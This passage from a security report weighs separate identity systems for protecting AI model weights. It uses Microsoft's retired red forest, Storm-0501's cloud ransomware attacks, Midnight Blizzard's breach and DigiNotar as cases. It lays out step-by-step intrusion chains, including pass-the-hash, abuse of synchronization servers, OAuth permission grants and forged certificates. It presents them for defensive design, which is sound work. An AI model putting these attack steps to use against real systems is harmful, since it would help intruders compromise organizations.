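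The model understates the risk of the two-system design because it treats the takeovers as independent. The same attacker may go after both systems, and an attacker able to break one has a better than average chance of breaking the other. Suppose a leading state targets the company one year in ten, and in that year has an 80 percent chance of taking over the corporate system and a 40 percent chance of taking over the separate one. Suppose the chances in other years are about 2 percent and 1 percent. The yearly averages are still 0.10 and 0.05, but the risk with both systems required rises from 0.025 to about 0.052. That is still lower than the 0.069 for the separate system alone, but by a much smaller margin than in the table.

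## Microsoft's red forest and why it was retired

Microsoft used to advise companies to build a second identity system for their most powerful administrators. It called this design the Enhanced Security Admin Environment (ESAE), but most engineers call it the red forest. In December 2020, Microsoft stopped recommending it to most organizations. Whether that decision counts against separate identity systems in general depends on what the red forest protected and why Microsoft changed its advice.

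### Stolen credentials and administrative tiers

Microsoft designed the red forest to address a weakness in how Windows networks handle logins. After someone logs in, a Windows machine may keep a scrambled form of their password, called a hash, so that they can open other systems without typing the password again. An attacker who controls the machine can copy the hash and use it to log in elsewhere as that person. A long password doesn't prevent this "pass-the-hash" attack, because the attacker doesn't need to guess the password.

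The damage from a compromised machine depends on who has used it. If a directory administrator logs in to an employee's laptop to fix a fault, they may leave behind credentials that give control of the whole company's systems.

Mar-Elia, a strategist at the security vendor Semperis, traces Microsoft's response to a white paper from 2012. A second version, two years later, introduced dedicated workstations for administrators and divided administrative work into three tiers:

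| Tier | What its administrators control | Where they must not log in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The directory, and anything that can change it | Ordinary servers and employees' workstations |
| 1 | Servers and business applications | Employees' workstations and the directory's own servers |
| 2 | Employees' workstations | Servers of any kind |

Microsoft's *Tier model for partitioning administrative privileges* restricts even the most powerful accounts. A Tier 0 administrator could technically fix a laptop, but the model forbids them from logging in to it because a less secure machine could expose their credentials.

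A directory administrator may therefore need up to four accounts, one for each tier and one for email and other everyday work (Loder, 2017, *Securing Privileged Access for the AD Admin*). Loder, a Microsoft field engineer, accepted three as a minimum because people ignore rules that are too burdensome.

Loder also warned that Tier 0 grows quickly. If the directory runs on virtual machines, the people who manage the virtual machine platform can control the directory, so they belong in Tier 0. Every server that uses an account with directory administrator rights also belongs there, as do that server's administrators. A company that follows these links may find that it has only one tier. Loder wanted about five credentials in Tier 0, rather than a hundred.

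### A separate forest for administrators

A company can enforce these tiers within a single forest. The red forest design also moves the directory administrators' accounts to a second forest. Everyone else's accounts stay in the original one, the production forest, with the company's applications and data.

The production forest has a one-way trust in the administrator forest. Administrators can log in to production machines with accounts from their own forest, but production accounts can't log in to the administrator forest.

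In Microsoft's *Implement ESAE forests*, an administrator's account belongs to the administrator forest but is only an ordinary user account there, while it has high privileges in the production forest. The organization using the design can also block the account from logging in to any machine in the administrator forest. An attacker who steals the account while its owner is working in production therefore can't use it to change the administrator forest. Selective authentication also limits which production machines accept the account.

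The administrator forest should be very small. Microsoft advised companies to run no applications in it, block its internet connections and check the software used to install it. Administrators work from dedicated workstations, as in the hardened design described earlier.

Few companies built all this without help. Microsoft's consultants designed and delivered ESAE as a service, and one of them, Jon, wrote in *Enhanced Security Administration Environment (ESAE)* that there was little public documentation. Jon said the consultants scripted much of the installation to make it repeatable.

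### How the design contains an attack

Consider a company with no tiers, where an attacker starts with one employee's workstation:

1. The employee opens a malicious email, and the attacker takes over the workstation.
2. The attacker finds credentials left there by a technician who also administers servers.
3. The attacker uses them to log in to a server, where a directory administrator has recently worked.
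4. The attacker takes that administrator's credentials and gains control of the directory.

With tiers, the attack should stall at step 2. The technician's workstation account has no rights over servers, and their server account has never been used on a workstation. The attacker might still spread to other workstations, which could be very damaging. They might also break into a server through a software flaw, but they would find no directory administrator's credentials there.

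The protections described so far come from the tiers, which the company could have set up without a second forest. The second forest helps if the attacker gains some power over the production directory, such as control of an account that can reset other people's passwords. In a single forest, a permissions mistake might let that account reset an administrator's password. With a red forest, the administrator's account is in another directory, where the attacker has no permissions.

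The protection is limited because the groups that grant control of the production forest are still in the production directory. An attacker who can edit those groups can add their own account and doesn't need an administrator's. Even if an attacker takes over the whole production forest, the administrator forest should stay secure, so the company has accounts it can trust when it starts to recover. But by then the attacker can read the company's data, which is in the production forest.

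The one-way trust also had a flaw. Windows has a feature called unconstrained delegation, in which a user gives a service their login credentials so that it can act for them. By default, this worked across forests. According to Microsoft's *Updates to TGT delegation across incoming trusts in Windows Server*, an attacker who controlled the trusting forest could obtain a user's credentials from the trusted forest and gain access to resources there. In the red forest design, production is the trusting forest, so an attacker who controlled production could gain access to the red forest, which the design was meant to prevent.

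The restrictions on administrators' accounts would have reduced the harm. Windows Server 2012 had introduced a setting to turn off this kind of delegation, but the default remained unsafe until Microsoft changed it for new trusts in May 2019 and for existing ones that July. This is a good reason to avoid even a one-way trust between two identity systems that don't need one.

### Why Microsoft withdrew the recommendation

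The retirement notice had appeared by December 5, 2020, when myseq's *Retirement of Enhanced Security Admin Environment ESAE* (2020) reported it. The SolarWinds breach became public about a week later, so public revelations about it are unlikely to have hastened the decision, although Mar-Elia thought that revelations from the breach probably had.

Microsoft's original explanation was harsher than its current one. joeware's *ESAE (aka Red Forest) is finally dead. About time* (2020), a blog post by an Active Directory specialist, quotes Microsoft as calling ESAE projects "often detrimental to overall security posture". Microsoft said the projects cost a lot, were hard to use and support, and protected only Active Directory administrators. It also said they offered only preventive controls, which try to keep attackers out but don't help detect those who get in.

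Microsoft has since dropped the word "detrimental" but still says that ESAE's complexity and operating costs create extra risk for an organization running it. It now puts more weight on the age of the design, which dates from a time when companies ran their directories on their own premises. The design left out cloud administrators and business users with sensitive access. Microsoft says the privileged access strategy that replaced ESAE is also quicker to deploy and needs less investment.

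The replacement relies heavily on Microsoft's cloud services. joeware accused the company of knowing about the red forest's problems all along and waiting until it had "something else to sell". Mar-Elia, who works for a company that sells protection for Active Directory, also noticed the sales pitch but thought the new strategy made some sense.

### What Microsoft kept

In its retirement notice, Microsoft accepts that the red forest can still suit isolated on-premises environments where cloud services may be unavailable, such as some critical infrastructure. It tells customers who already have a red forest that there is "no urgency" to replace it if they run it as designed, but that they should add the newer protections for people it doesn't cover. Microsoft also still recommends several of the red forest's components, including dedicated workstations and multifactor authentication for administrators.

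*Secure Active Directory with the rapid modernization plan* (2024), an article in the trade magazine ADMIN, reported that many companies still used the design. Three years after the retirement, Khushi (2023) asked for help on a Microsoft forum, in *How to configure the Enhanced Security Admin Environment (ESAE) architecture*, because a client still required a red forest and Khushi could find no instructions for building one.

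The tiers are also still in use, although Microsoft has retired the red forest. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, published *Cyber attacks and remediation* (2025), a guide to regaining control of Tier 0 after a breach. In SensePost's *From flat networks to locked up domains with tiering models* (2026), a security tester with seven years' experience argues that without proper tiers, security tools alone won't save an organization after a major compromise.

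Microsoft itself is the most important exception. According to a note in the retirement notice, it still operates a similar architecture internally because of the "extreme security requirements" of providing cloud services to organizations around the world.

Microsoft described how it protects its own administrators in an article that covers its work up to at least 2018. The company built an isolated environment for its administrative tools and services, with as few dependencies as possible on the rest of the company. Administrators had a different identity for each service they managed, all separate from their corporate identities. They could enter the environment only from secure workstations, which ran approved software and came from a dedicated manufacturing line.

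A dedicated team worked around the clock to support more than 40,000 administrators. Engineers had to review every application before it could run on the workstations, and delivering the machines securely to remote countries was difficult. Some employees resented losing the freedom to choose their own tools.

Microsoft still pursues separation in its own systems. Its *Secure Future Initiative overview* sets the goal of isolating tenants and systems from one another, with "no implicit trust between them". Its July 2026 progress report, *Securing our future*, puts "cross-boundary credential isolation" at 98.7 percent. The report does not define the measure, but the remaining 1.3 percent presumably includes credentials that still work across a boundary, and an attacker may need only one of them.

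### Failure or excessive cost

The case for a separate weight identity system would be much weaker if the red forest had failed as a security barrier. The best evidence that it did is the delegation flaw, which undermined the boundary between forests. But Microsoft fixed the flaw more than a year before the retirement and did not mention it in the notice. Microsoft also did not report that attackers had broken into customers' administrator forests.

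joeware's main objection was that the design assumes a company runs its production forest badly but somehow runs the red forest well. This applies to any second identity system that the same people operate. One answer is that a directory with a few accounts and no applications is easier to run well than one that serves a whole company. However, joeware blamed consultants who designed red forests without ever having to support one, and a small system can still suffer from that. A commenter with 20 years' experience of large directories disagreed and said that tiers with temporary privileges work very well when administrators understand them.

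In 2018, myseq evaluated the red forest and found it secure but too costly for most companies to operate. Mar-Elia writes that many management tools worked poorly or not at all across forests, and that the extra infrastructure was a lot of work for a modest gain. Even when Microsoft still recommended an administrator forest, it left that step for the last stage of its plan, after companies had spent months on simpler measures.

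Many companies never built a red forest. In 2017, Loder was still visiting customers who had adopted none of Microsoft's guidance on privileged accounts, including its advice to give administrators separate accounts. A company that struggles to maintain separate accounts is unlikely to run a second forest well.

Running a red forest can also make a company less secure overall if it takes engineers away from patching and monitoring the production forest. This is probably what Microsoft meant by "detrimental", and it matches the earlier example in which a distracted team made two systems riskier than one. But neither Microsoft, in its notice, nor these critics compared breach rates at companies with and without a red forest, so it is hard to say how much protection red forests provided for the money.

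### Whether an AI lab resembles Microsoft or its customers

For an AI company aiming for SL3 or below, Microsoft's advice to its ordinary customers is a reasonable guide, since a single hardened system can be enough against the attackers the company expects. A company aiming for SL4 is more like Microsoft itself, because it expects capable state attackers and the theft of its weights could harm people well beyond the company. It probably can't match Microsoft's support operation, but it may have only dozens or hundreds of people to support rather than 40,000. At SL5, where most of the weights are on a network with no outside connection, the weight environment also resembles the isolated sites for which Microsoft still accepts a red forest.

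Few AI companies would want to copy the red forest exactly, because it was built for on-premises Active Directory. OpenAI's research environment, for example, used Microsoft's cloud identity service. The closest cloud equivalent is a separate tenant. Microsoft (2026) includes isolated tenants in its guidance for critical systems, although it considers a single production tenant ideal for simplicity.

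### Isolating administrators or isolating an asset

The red forest isolated the people who administer a whole company. A weight identity system would isolate the people and machines that use one asset, which would avoid some of the problems that led Microsoft to retire the red forest. Researchers who can read the weights would have accounts in the separate system from the start, whereas the red forest would have left them out. The weights would also be inside the protected boundary, while a company with a red forest could lose all its data even if its administrator forest remained intact.

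The trust between the two systems is also easier to remove. Red forest administrators had to log in to production machines, so the production forest had to accept their accounts and their tools had to work across the boundary. Researchers do not need their weight accounts to open corporate email or documents. If neither system accepts the other's accounts, a flaw like the one in delegation cannot expose credentials through a trust between them.

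Microsoft could keep applications out of the administrator forest because it held little besides accounts, but researchers in a weight environment have to bring in code and data, run experiments and take out results. An attacker can exploit each of these activities. Microsoft faced a milder form of this problem with developers, who generally need more flexibility than administrators, and began to explore a different security approach for them.

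The weight environment would also need its own Tier 0. A researcher who can run a model shouldn't be able to change who else has access, and the few people who can change access should use separate accounts and workstations for that work. By Loder's rule, anyone who can control those accounts or the machines they run on belongs in Tier 0, whatever their job title.

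## Partial separation with dedicated cloud tenants and unsynchronized accounts

A company can cut most of the links between its corporate accounts and its weights without changing identity vendors. It opens a second tenant with the same vendor, creates new accounts there for the people who work with the weights, and copies nothing from the corporate directory. This is less work than building an identity system from scratch, because the vendor still runs the servers, fixes the software and manages the signing keys. A company whose research environment already runs on Entra ID, as OpenAI's did in 2024, would also not have to learn a new product.

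How well partial separation protects the weights depends on which links between its identity systems the company removes. Synchronization, which automatically copies accounts from one directory to another, is one of the most dangerous links.

### How synchronization spreads a compromise

Many companies ran Active Directory on their own premises before they moved to cloud services. They installed a program, such as Microsoft's Entra Connect Sync, to copy users, groups and devices into the cloud directory so that employees would not need a second password. In its most common setting, Entra Connect Sync also copies password hashes, so a new password works in the cloud within minutes.

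Synchronization gives an attacker who controls the on-premises directory power over the cloud accounts too. The attacker can reset an employee's password in the directory, wait a few minutes and try the new password in the cloud. If a synchronized group grants rights in the cloud, the attacker can add an account to that group. The cloud service accepts both changes as genuine because they arrive through the channel the company set up.

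The server that runs the program is also a target. According to Microsoft's *Storm-0501 ransomware attacks expanding to hybrid cloud environments* (2024), installing the program creates at least one service account in each directory, and the server usually keeps the credentials for both. An attacker who extracts these credentials may be able to set the cloud password of any synchronized user. Microsoft has since reduced the cloud service account's permissions to make this harder.

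Microsoft names synchronization and federation as the two main routes from a compromised company network into its cloud. The SolarWinds attackers used federation.

### Storm-0501's attacks in 2024 and 2025

Storm-0501 is Microsoft's name for a criminal group that extorts organizations. In September 2024, Microsoft described the group's attacks on US targets in government, manufacturing, transportation and law enforcement. The group broke in through unpatched servers, among other routes, and collected credentials until it controlled the on-premises directory. It then located the synchronization servers and extracted the passwords of their service accounts.

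Some victims had an easier route from the directory to the cloud. A stolen directory administrator account had a matching cloud account that held the Global Administrator role, which controls a whole tenant, and lacked multifactor authentication. Once the group controlled a tenant, it registered its own domain as a trusted source of logins. It could then sign tokens for any user, so resetting employees' passwords would not have locked it out.

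The second case is more relevant to a company that is considering separate tenants, because the victim already had several. Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025), published that August, describes an attack on a large enterprise made up of subsidiaries. Each subsidiary had its own Active Directory domain, and different subsidiaries had separate cloud tenants. But the domains trusted one another, and some synchronized to more than one tenant. The attack went as follows:

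1. The group gained control of one domain and took over a synchronization server that the company's security software did not cover.
2. It used the server's service account to map the first tenant, and then tried to log in as several privileged users. Multifactor authentication and the tenant's other access rules blocked it.
3. It crossed to another domain and took over a second synchronization server, which served a second tenant.
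4. In the second tenant, it found a synchronized machine account that was a Global Administrator and had no second factor registered. It reset the account's password on premises, and synchronization copied the new password to the cloud.
5. It logged in and registered a second factor of its own. The tenant also required a device that belonged to both directories, so the group moved between the company's machines until it found a server that qualified.

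As Global Administrator, the group made itself owner of every Azure subscription it could find. A subscription is the unit in which a customer rents and manages cloud resources. The group copied data out of the company's cloud storage, deleted much of what was left, including backups, and demanded a ransom over Microsoft Teams.

Hardening worked in the first tenant, where stolen passwords were not enough. The second tenant fell because of one neglected account, and its separation from the first did not help because the same network of trusted domains lay underneath both. The device rule had a similar weakness, since it relied partly on the compromised on-premises directory. In June 2026, Microsoft warned that this kind of shared identity can become "a bridge that bypasses tenant boundaries", as Daily.Entra.News' *Microsoft Entra hybrid identity and isolation multitenant guide* (2026) records.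 (The site tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation.)

Microsoft wrote in 2024 that synchronization does not carry over passwords for accounts with administrative roles in the cloud. However, it reported that in the 2025 attack, synchronization carried over a Global Administrator's password. These reports are hard to reconcile, so a company would be unwise to rely on the exemption.

Storm-0501 is not a state agency, and it picks its victims opportunistically. So even a company that expects attacks only from criminals, and is aiming for SL3 or below, has good reason to stop synchronizing its powerful accounts.

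### Cloud-only accounts

Cloud-only accounts avoid inherited compromise because they exist in the cloud directory and are not synchronized from an on-premises account. If the Global Administrator account in the 2025 attack had been cloud-only, the group would have had no on-premises password to reset.

Microsoft recommends cloud-only accounts for everyone who administers its cloud services. These administrators should log in with multifactor authentication, from workstations that the cloud service manages. Synchronized accounts should have no privileges beyond those of an ordinary user, whether granted directly or through nested groups. Microsoft also advises treating the owners of access groups as privileged, because they can add members.

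This guidance lets ordinary employees keep their synchronized accounts, which is not strict enough for model weights. A researcher with no administrative role may still be able to read the weights. An attacker who controls the on-premises directory could reset that researcher's password and would then only have to get past the second factor. Everyone who can read the weights therefore needs an unsynchronized account, and so do the machine accounts that run training jobs.

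The drawback is that someone has to manage these accounts separately. For test tenants, Microsoft advises in Daily.Entra.News' *Microsoft Entra nonproduction environments multitenant guidance* (2026) that a company may need custom software to create local accounts, and needs a way to trace each one to an employee. Disabling a departing researcher's corporate account will no longer shut them out of the weights. One solution is a signal from the personnel database that can close weight accounts but never open them. An attacker who abused this signal could disrupt work by locking researchers out, but could not use it to get in.

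### Break-glass accounts

A company that cuts its tenant off from the corporate directory also loses a way to regain access if its administrators are locked out. Microsoft lists several ways this can happen. For example, a phone network may fail when administrators need it for their second factor, or the last Global Administrator may leave. A stricter design can cause a less obvious lockout if every administrator needs approval to activate their role and nobody with an active role remains to approve it.

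A break-glass account is meant for these emergencies. Microsoft advises customers to keep at least two, both cloud-only, with the Global Administrator role permanently active. They should use a hardware key or certificate, and a different login method from the one administrators use every day, so that one fault doesn't disable both methods. The credentials should be kept in fireproof safes at separate locations. In its guidance about on-premises attacks, Microsoft also warns against storing them in an on-premises password vault, which an intruder on the corporate network might open.

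The company should test these accounts at least every 90 days and set an alert for every login with them. It should also change the safe's combination when anyone who knows it leaves.

Microsoft tells customers to exempt break-glass accounts from access rules that could block a login, because those rules might fail in the same emergency. Staff are supposed to use these accounts only from a secure workstation, but the exemption also removes the rule that would normally enforce this. In a weight tenant, one person with an account's hardware key might be able to bypass every requirement for a colleague's approval. The company could reduce this risk by keeping the key and its PIN in separate safes that different people can open.

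### A second account compared with a second tenant

A cloud-only account in the corporate tenant escapes the on-premises directory but not the corporate tenant's administrators. Microsoft's *Resource isolation with multiple tenants* explains what a second tenant adds. It has its own administrator roles, settings and logs, and users of the first tenant cannot see what is in it. These are the main differences for a company protecting weights:

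| | Second account in the corporate tenant | Account in a separate weight tenant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Administrators | Corporate Global Administrators control both of a researcher's accounts | The weight tenant can have different administrators |
| Policies | Tenant-wide settings have to suit office work too | Weight administrators can choose the strictest settings |
| Application consents | An application with tenant-wide rights can affect both accounts | Weight administrators choose which applications to admit |
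| Guest invitations | Unnecessary | Optional, and they let people in with a corporate login |
| Cross-tenant trust | Unnecessary | Optional, and it accepts the corporate tenant's checks of second factors and devices |
| Subscriptions and billing | A corporate Global Administrator can take over the subscription that holds the weights | The weight tenant can have its own subscription, but shared billing may still link the two |

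Three of the advantages in the right-hand column depend on choices that make the second tenant less convenient. The easiest way to give researchers access is to invite them as guests, which spares them from managing new credentials but makes the weight tenant depend on corporate sign-on again. Microsoft states that such an arrangement provides "only resource isolation" and leaves the risks to identities in place. Deleting a corporate account by mistake may also cut its owner off from the second tenant.

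The weight tenant can also accept the corporate tenant's checks of a guest's second factor and laptop. This saves the researcher a second prompt, but an intruder who controls the corporate tenant may be able to satisfy both checks. For full isolation, Microsoft recommends disabling all collaboration between the tenants and using only local accounts. Its example is Fabrikam, a fictional company that puts its customer-facing software in a separate tenant so that a compromised employee account can't affect customers.

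The subscription that contains the weights also has to move to the separate tenant. Microsoft says that an Azure subscription relies on one tenant to authenticate its users. If the storage stays in a corporate subscription, a corporate Global Administrator can take ownership of it, as Storm-0501 did. Microsoft's *Considerations and recommendations for multi-tenant Azure landing zone scenarios* warns that moving a subscription later is complex, so creating the separate tenant before the weights exist is easier.

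A newer Microsoft product could restore some of the links by default. *Microsoft Entra Tenant Governance* (Dadzie, 2026) describes tools that let one central tenant administer others. An administrator in a particular group in the central tenant can receive a role in the other tenants without having an account there. A tenant that an employee creates through the product starts under the central tenant's control and is linked to the company's billing account. The billing link helps the company recover the tenant if everyone loses administrative access.

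This is a sensible way to manage forgotten test tenants, but it would put a weight tenant back under corporate control. Anyone who could edit the right corporate group could become an administrator of the weight tenant. Someone who controlled the billing account might also get in through the recovery process. A company that wants isolation should not set up the governance relationship, and should protect the billing account almost as carefully as the tenant. It could still use the product's discovery tool, which lists other tenants connected through guests, applications or billing, to look for unintended links.

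### Midnight Blizzard's move from a test tenant to corporate email

Microsoft suffered a breach through a link between tenants. On January 12, 2024, it detected an intrusion by Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation-state attack* (2024), published on January 25, explains how the group reached the company's email.

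The group first guessed the password of an account in an old test tenant. It tried a few common passwords on a small number of accounts, slowly enough to avoid detection, and the account it got into had no multifactor authentication. In that tenant, it found an old test application with high privileges in Microsoft's corporate environment. The application used OAuth, a standard that lets software act with permissions that a user or administrator has granted it.

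The group created more applications and a new user account, which it used to approve the applications' access to the corporate environment. It then used the old test application to give the new ones permission to open mailboxes, which let them read employees' corporate email without logging in as those employees.

On March 8, Microsoft reported that the group had used information from the stolen emails to get into some source code repositories and internal systems, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2024). Microsoft had found no evidence that its hosted customer-facing systems were compromised. This is consistent with its practice of giving administrators separate identities for those services, but it does not prove that the separation stopped the group.

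The two tenants had separate accounts, but the attackers crossed between them through an application that the more sensitive tenant trusted. A weight tenant should therefore reject applications whose owners or definitions are in a less protected tenant. In newer advice reproduced by Daily.Entra.News, Microsoft tells customers not to use an application in production if it is defined in a test tenant. Researchers should also keep credentials for the weights out of corporate email, since the stolen messages helped the attackers get further.

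The breach also supports having fewer tenants. The attackers got in through an extra tenant that lacked multifactor authentication, which Microsoft said its current policies would require for a new tenant. A company that creates a tenant for model weights has to maintain it at least as well as its corporate one, and probably has to keep finding and closing old test tenants too.

### Separate organizations at Amazon and Google

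In Amazon Web Services, the closest equivalent to a separate tenant is a second organization with its own management account. An organization groups a customer's accounts, which hold resources as well as users, and its management account can restrict what the others do. When the management account's administrators create another account in the organization, Amazon by default also sets up a role that lets them administer it. An account that holds the weights is therefore still exposed to corporate administrators if it belongs to the corporate organization.

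In Google Cloud, an organization belongs to a Google Workspace or Cloud Identity account, which holds the users. The super administrators of that account can grant themselves control of the organization's resources, even if the weights are in a separate project. The company would therefore need a second Cloud Identity account with different super administrators. At either vendor, the second organization would lose much of its value if it accepted logins from the corporate identity provider.

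### What the two tenants still share

The earlier calculation of whether a second system is worthwhile used *c* for the fraction of takeovers of the corporate identity system that spread to the weights. If the weight tenant's administrators have synchronized accounts, *c* may be close to 1. Using cloud-only accounts and banning guests and outside applications could make *c* much smaller. These measures don't reduce the risk of a common-cause failure at the vendor, because Microsoft runs its customers' tenants on a shared service and separates them logically.

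Shared laptops and management tools can also connect the tenants. For maximum isolation, Daily.Entra.News' *Microsoft Entra tenants for critical business systems guidance* (2026) suggests separate devices as well as separate accounts. The weight tenant can manage those devices itself.

The company also has to decide who runs the second tenant. According to the same guidance, a second tenant means extra work on security settings and monitoring, and paying for duplicate licenses. A small company may give the job to the people who already run the corporate tenant, because they know the product, but then one bribed or deceived administrator could give an attacker access to both tenants.

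## Full separation with the organization's own certificates and identity provider

Two tenants from the same vendor still depend on that vendor's software and signing keys. A company can remove this dependence by running the second identity system itself and giving each researcher a smart card that holds a certificate. The weight environment then checks the card against a root key that the company created and controls, so neither the corporate sign-on service nor its vendor takes part in the login.

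### How certificate login works

The company sets up two certificate authorities, which are systems that sign certificates. The root authority signs little except the issuing authority's certificate, so the company can keep it switched off most of the year, on a computer with no network connection. The issuing authority signs the researchers' certificates. If an intruder takes over the issuing authority, the company can use the root to revoke it and create a new one, without replacing the root key on every server.

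A researcher gets a card as follows:

1. The researcher visits the issuing office, where an officer checks their identity and their approval for weight access.
2. The card's chip generates a private key and a matching public key. The private key never leaves the chip.
3. The card sends the public key to the issuing authority and signs the request, which proves that it holds the private key.
4. The issuing authority signs a certificate that links the public key to the researcher's name and sets an expiry date.
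5. The researcher chooses a PIN. The chip locks after a few wrong guesses.

At each login, the weight environment checks that the signatures on the researcher's certificate lead back to its own copy of the root, and that nobody has revoked the certificate. It also sends a random challenge, which the chip signs once the researcher enters the PIN. A correct signature shows that the card is present, so nobody can log in with a copied certificate alone.

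*Assured Identity for Enterprise Level Security* (Simpson and Foltz, 2017) describes a system of this kind for the US Air Force, built on government smart cards. The user and the server prove their identities to each other. The certificate on the card identifies the user but grants no permissions. A separate service signs a statement of what the user may do, and an application accepts the statement only if it names the same person as the certificate. In an environment that holds model weights, someone who stole the key used to sign permissions would still need a valid card to log in.

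### What an intruder in the corporate system can do

An intruder who fully controls the corporate identity provider can reset passwords, forge tokens and register new hardware keys, but none of this gives them a private key that the weight environment accepts. If the company also has a corporate certificate authority, the intruder may be able to issue a certificate in a researcher's name. The weight environment will reject that certificate because it does not chain to the environment's own root certificate.

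This protection depends on the trust store, the list of root certificates that a server accepts. Anyone who can add a root to the list can make the server accept their own certificates. NIST's catalog includes a control for managing trust stores across an organization, although FedRAMP doesn't include it in any baseline. A company with a separate weight environment should be careful with that control, because a company-wide tool for updating trust stores could let a corporate administrator add a root to the weight environment. When the weight environment checks staff logins, it should also ignore the public certificate authorities that operating systems accept by default.

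An intruder could still steal a card and its PIN, take over a laptop while its owner is logged in, or attack the issuing authority.

### Key ceremonies and in-person issuance

Companies usually create a root key at a key ceremony, a scripted event in front of witnesses. The staff start a computer that has never been on a network and generate the key inside a hardware security module. They can set the module to work only when, say, three of five custodians are present with their own cards. They sign the issuing authority's certificate, make a protected backup of the root key and lock the equipment away. The witnesses can later confirm that nobody made an extra copy.

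The issuing authority's key also belongs in a hardware security module, but the company needs that key far more often, which gives an intruder more chances to misuse it.

In-person issuance would be slow for a whole company but is practical for the few people who work directly with weights. At SL3, RAND would limit flexible access with restricted output to 100 people, direct access on an isolated network to 50, and the ability to copy weights to 20. These groups would need at most 170 cards, which one officer could issue in about two weeks at half an hour each. People who use narrower interfaces would add to the total.

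### Smart cards compared with FIDO keys

The hardware keys in the earlier sections follow the FIDO standard. They resist phishing about as well as smart cards do, but companies normally register them with an identity provider, so they offer much weaker protection than smart cards if an intruder controls that provider.

| | Smart card with its own root | FIDO key registered with the corporate provider |
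| --- | --- | --- |
| Protection against a fake login page | The signature covers the connection to one server | The signature covers the site's address |
| Proof that the key belongs to the researcher | A certificate that leads back to the root | An entry in the provider's database |
| What control of the corporate provider gives an intruder | Nothing that the weight environment accepts | The power to register a new key or forge a token |
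| Canceling a lost device | Revoke the certificate and get the news to every server | Delete the entry |
| Use on an isolated network | Needs a copy of the root and recent revocation data | Needs an identity provider on that network |

A company can get much of the same independence by registering FIDO keys directly with the weight environment, as in NIST's bound authenticator arrangement. For fifty researchers and one login server, this is probably the better choice, because it needs no root key or revocation list. Certificates become more useful when many servers have to check logins independently, or when machines also need accounts. A server that runs training jobs can keep a private key in its own security chip and log in with a certificate.

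### The DigiNotar breach

Certificates concentrate a lot of power in the issuing authority, as the Dutch company DigiNotar found in 2011. It issued certificates for websites, legally binding signatures and government services, and browsers around the world accepted them. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, investigated the breach for the security company Fox-IT and reconstructed the main events:

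1. On June 17, an intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers, and by June 29 had reached computers on its office network.
2. On July 1, the intruder tunneled through other compromised machines to the certificate servers, which could not be reached directly from the internet.
3. The intruder first tried to issue false certificates on July 2 and succeeded on July 10.
4. On July 19, DigiNotar restored a broken automatic test that compared its certificates with its office records. The test revealed false certificates. The company revoked the ones it knew about and thought it had contained the breach.
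5. On August 28, a Gmail user reported a browser warning about a false Google certificate that DigiNotar had missed. Attackers had been using it for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all in Iran.

DigiNotar had some of the protections a company would want for its own root. It kept the certificate servers in a highly secure room and on their own network segment, and the keys in a hardware security module. But the firewall allowed many exceptions between segments. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* quotes Fox-IT's interim finding that all the certificate servers belonged to one Windows domain, where a single weak password gave access to them all. According to CIO's *One year after DigiNotar breach, Fox-IT details extent of compromise*, the intruder had obtained a domain administrator's credentials.

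A private issuing authority is exposed in the same way if its server belongs to the corporate domain. Corporate directory administrators can then log in to the server and issue certificates for the weight environment, even if the company protects the offline root well.

The hardware security module did not prevent misuse of the keys. DigiNotar's staff activated keys by inserting smart cards, but the company could not provide records of when they had done so. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that some servers had automatically signed revocation lists, which required an active key. Staff had therefore left some keys active, so the intruder probably didn't have to steal them. The smart card for one certificate authority, which handled retail payments, was reportedly in a vault throughout the intrusion.

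A company that issues cards only by appointment can keep the issuing key inactive the rest of the time. It would need a separate key that cannot issue certificates to sign revocation information automatically.

DigiNotar also kept its logs on the servers that the intruder controlled, so a lack of suspicious entries did not rule out misuse. Its software may also have been able to produce false certificates identical to real ones except for the public key. The investigators could no longer rely on any certificate from the affected authorities. On September 1, DigiNotar changed its status service to approve only certificates on a list of known valid ones, and the company was bankrupt less than three weeks later.

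A weight environment with a hundred users can use such a list from the start. The issuing officers would record each certificate's public key and serial number in a register that the issuing server cannot change. An intruder who took over the issuing authority would then have to alter the register too. Although it would not recover stolen weights, replacing a hundred cards after a breach would be much easier than replacing certificates across a country, as happened after the DigiNotar breach.

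### Templates, revocation and enrollment

A certificate authority can also issue a dangerous certificate while working as its administrators configured it. In 2021, researchers drew attention to this problem in Active Directory Certificate Services, Microsoft's software for running a private authority. The software uses templates that set who may request a certificate, what it can be used for and where the name on it comes from. If a template lets any employee request a login certificate and choose the name on it, an ordinary employee can get a certificate with genuine signatures in an administrator's name.

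The corporate certificate authority's templates are stored in Active Directory, where directory administrators can change them. Adding a template for weight access there would therefore undo much of the separation. A small certificate authority outside the corporate directory could have one template for people and one for machines, with the issuing officer filling in each name.

Revocation is harder to get right. A revocation list is a signed list of certificates that the authority has canceled before their expiry dates. Servers use a saved copy until it expires, so if a list is valid for a week, a thief with a stolen card and PIN may have up to a week to use them. The control that FedRAMP applies to its Class C and D systems requires servers to check a certificate's status and keep a local copy of revocation data, which lets them keep working during a short outage.

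The company must also decide what happens when a server's local copy of the revocation list expires. If servers then reject every login, a missed update stops research, but if they keep accepting logins, an attacker who blocks updates can keep using a revoked card. Even the offline root has to sign a new list from time to time to confirm that the issuing authority is still valid, and a company that forgets to do this can lock everyone out.

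Short-lived certificates avoid most of this. Simpson and Foltz give users who have no smart card a temporary certificate that lasts at most 90 minutes, and applications don't check whether it has been revoked. But the company has to run an issuing service that is available all day, which is more exposed to attack than an authority that staff turn on for appointments.

Simpson and Foltz's method also shows how enrollment can weaken a strong credential. A user without a card enters a name and then a one-time code sent by email or phone, sometimes with further checks. The basic version gets an assurance score of 0.25, compared with 0.80 for a smart card, on a scale they call arbitrary. The data owner can reject low scores. Simpson and Foltz acknowledge that an attacker might manipulate identities.

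If a weight environment sent such codes to corporate email, an intruder in the corporate system could obtain a valid certificate. The intruder could also obtain one through a renewal website behind corporate sign-on or a careless process for replacing lost cards.

### Failures at identity vendors

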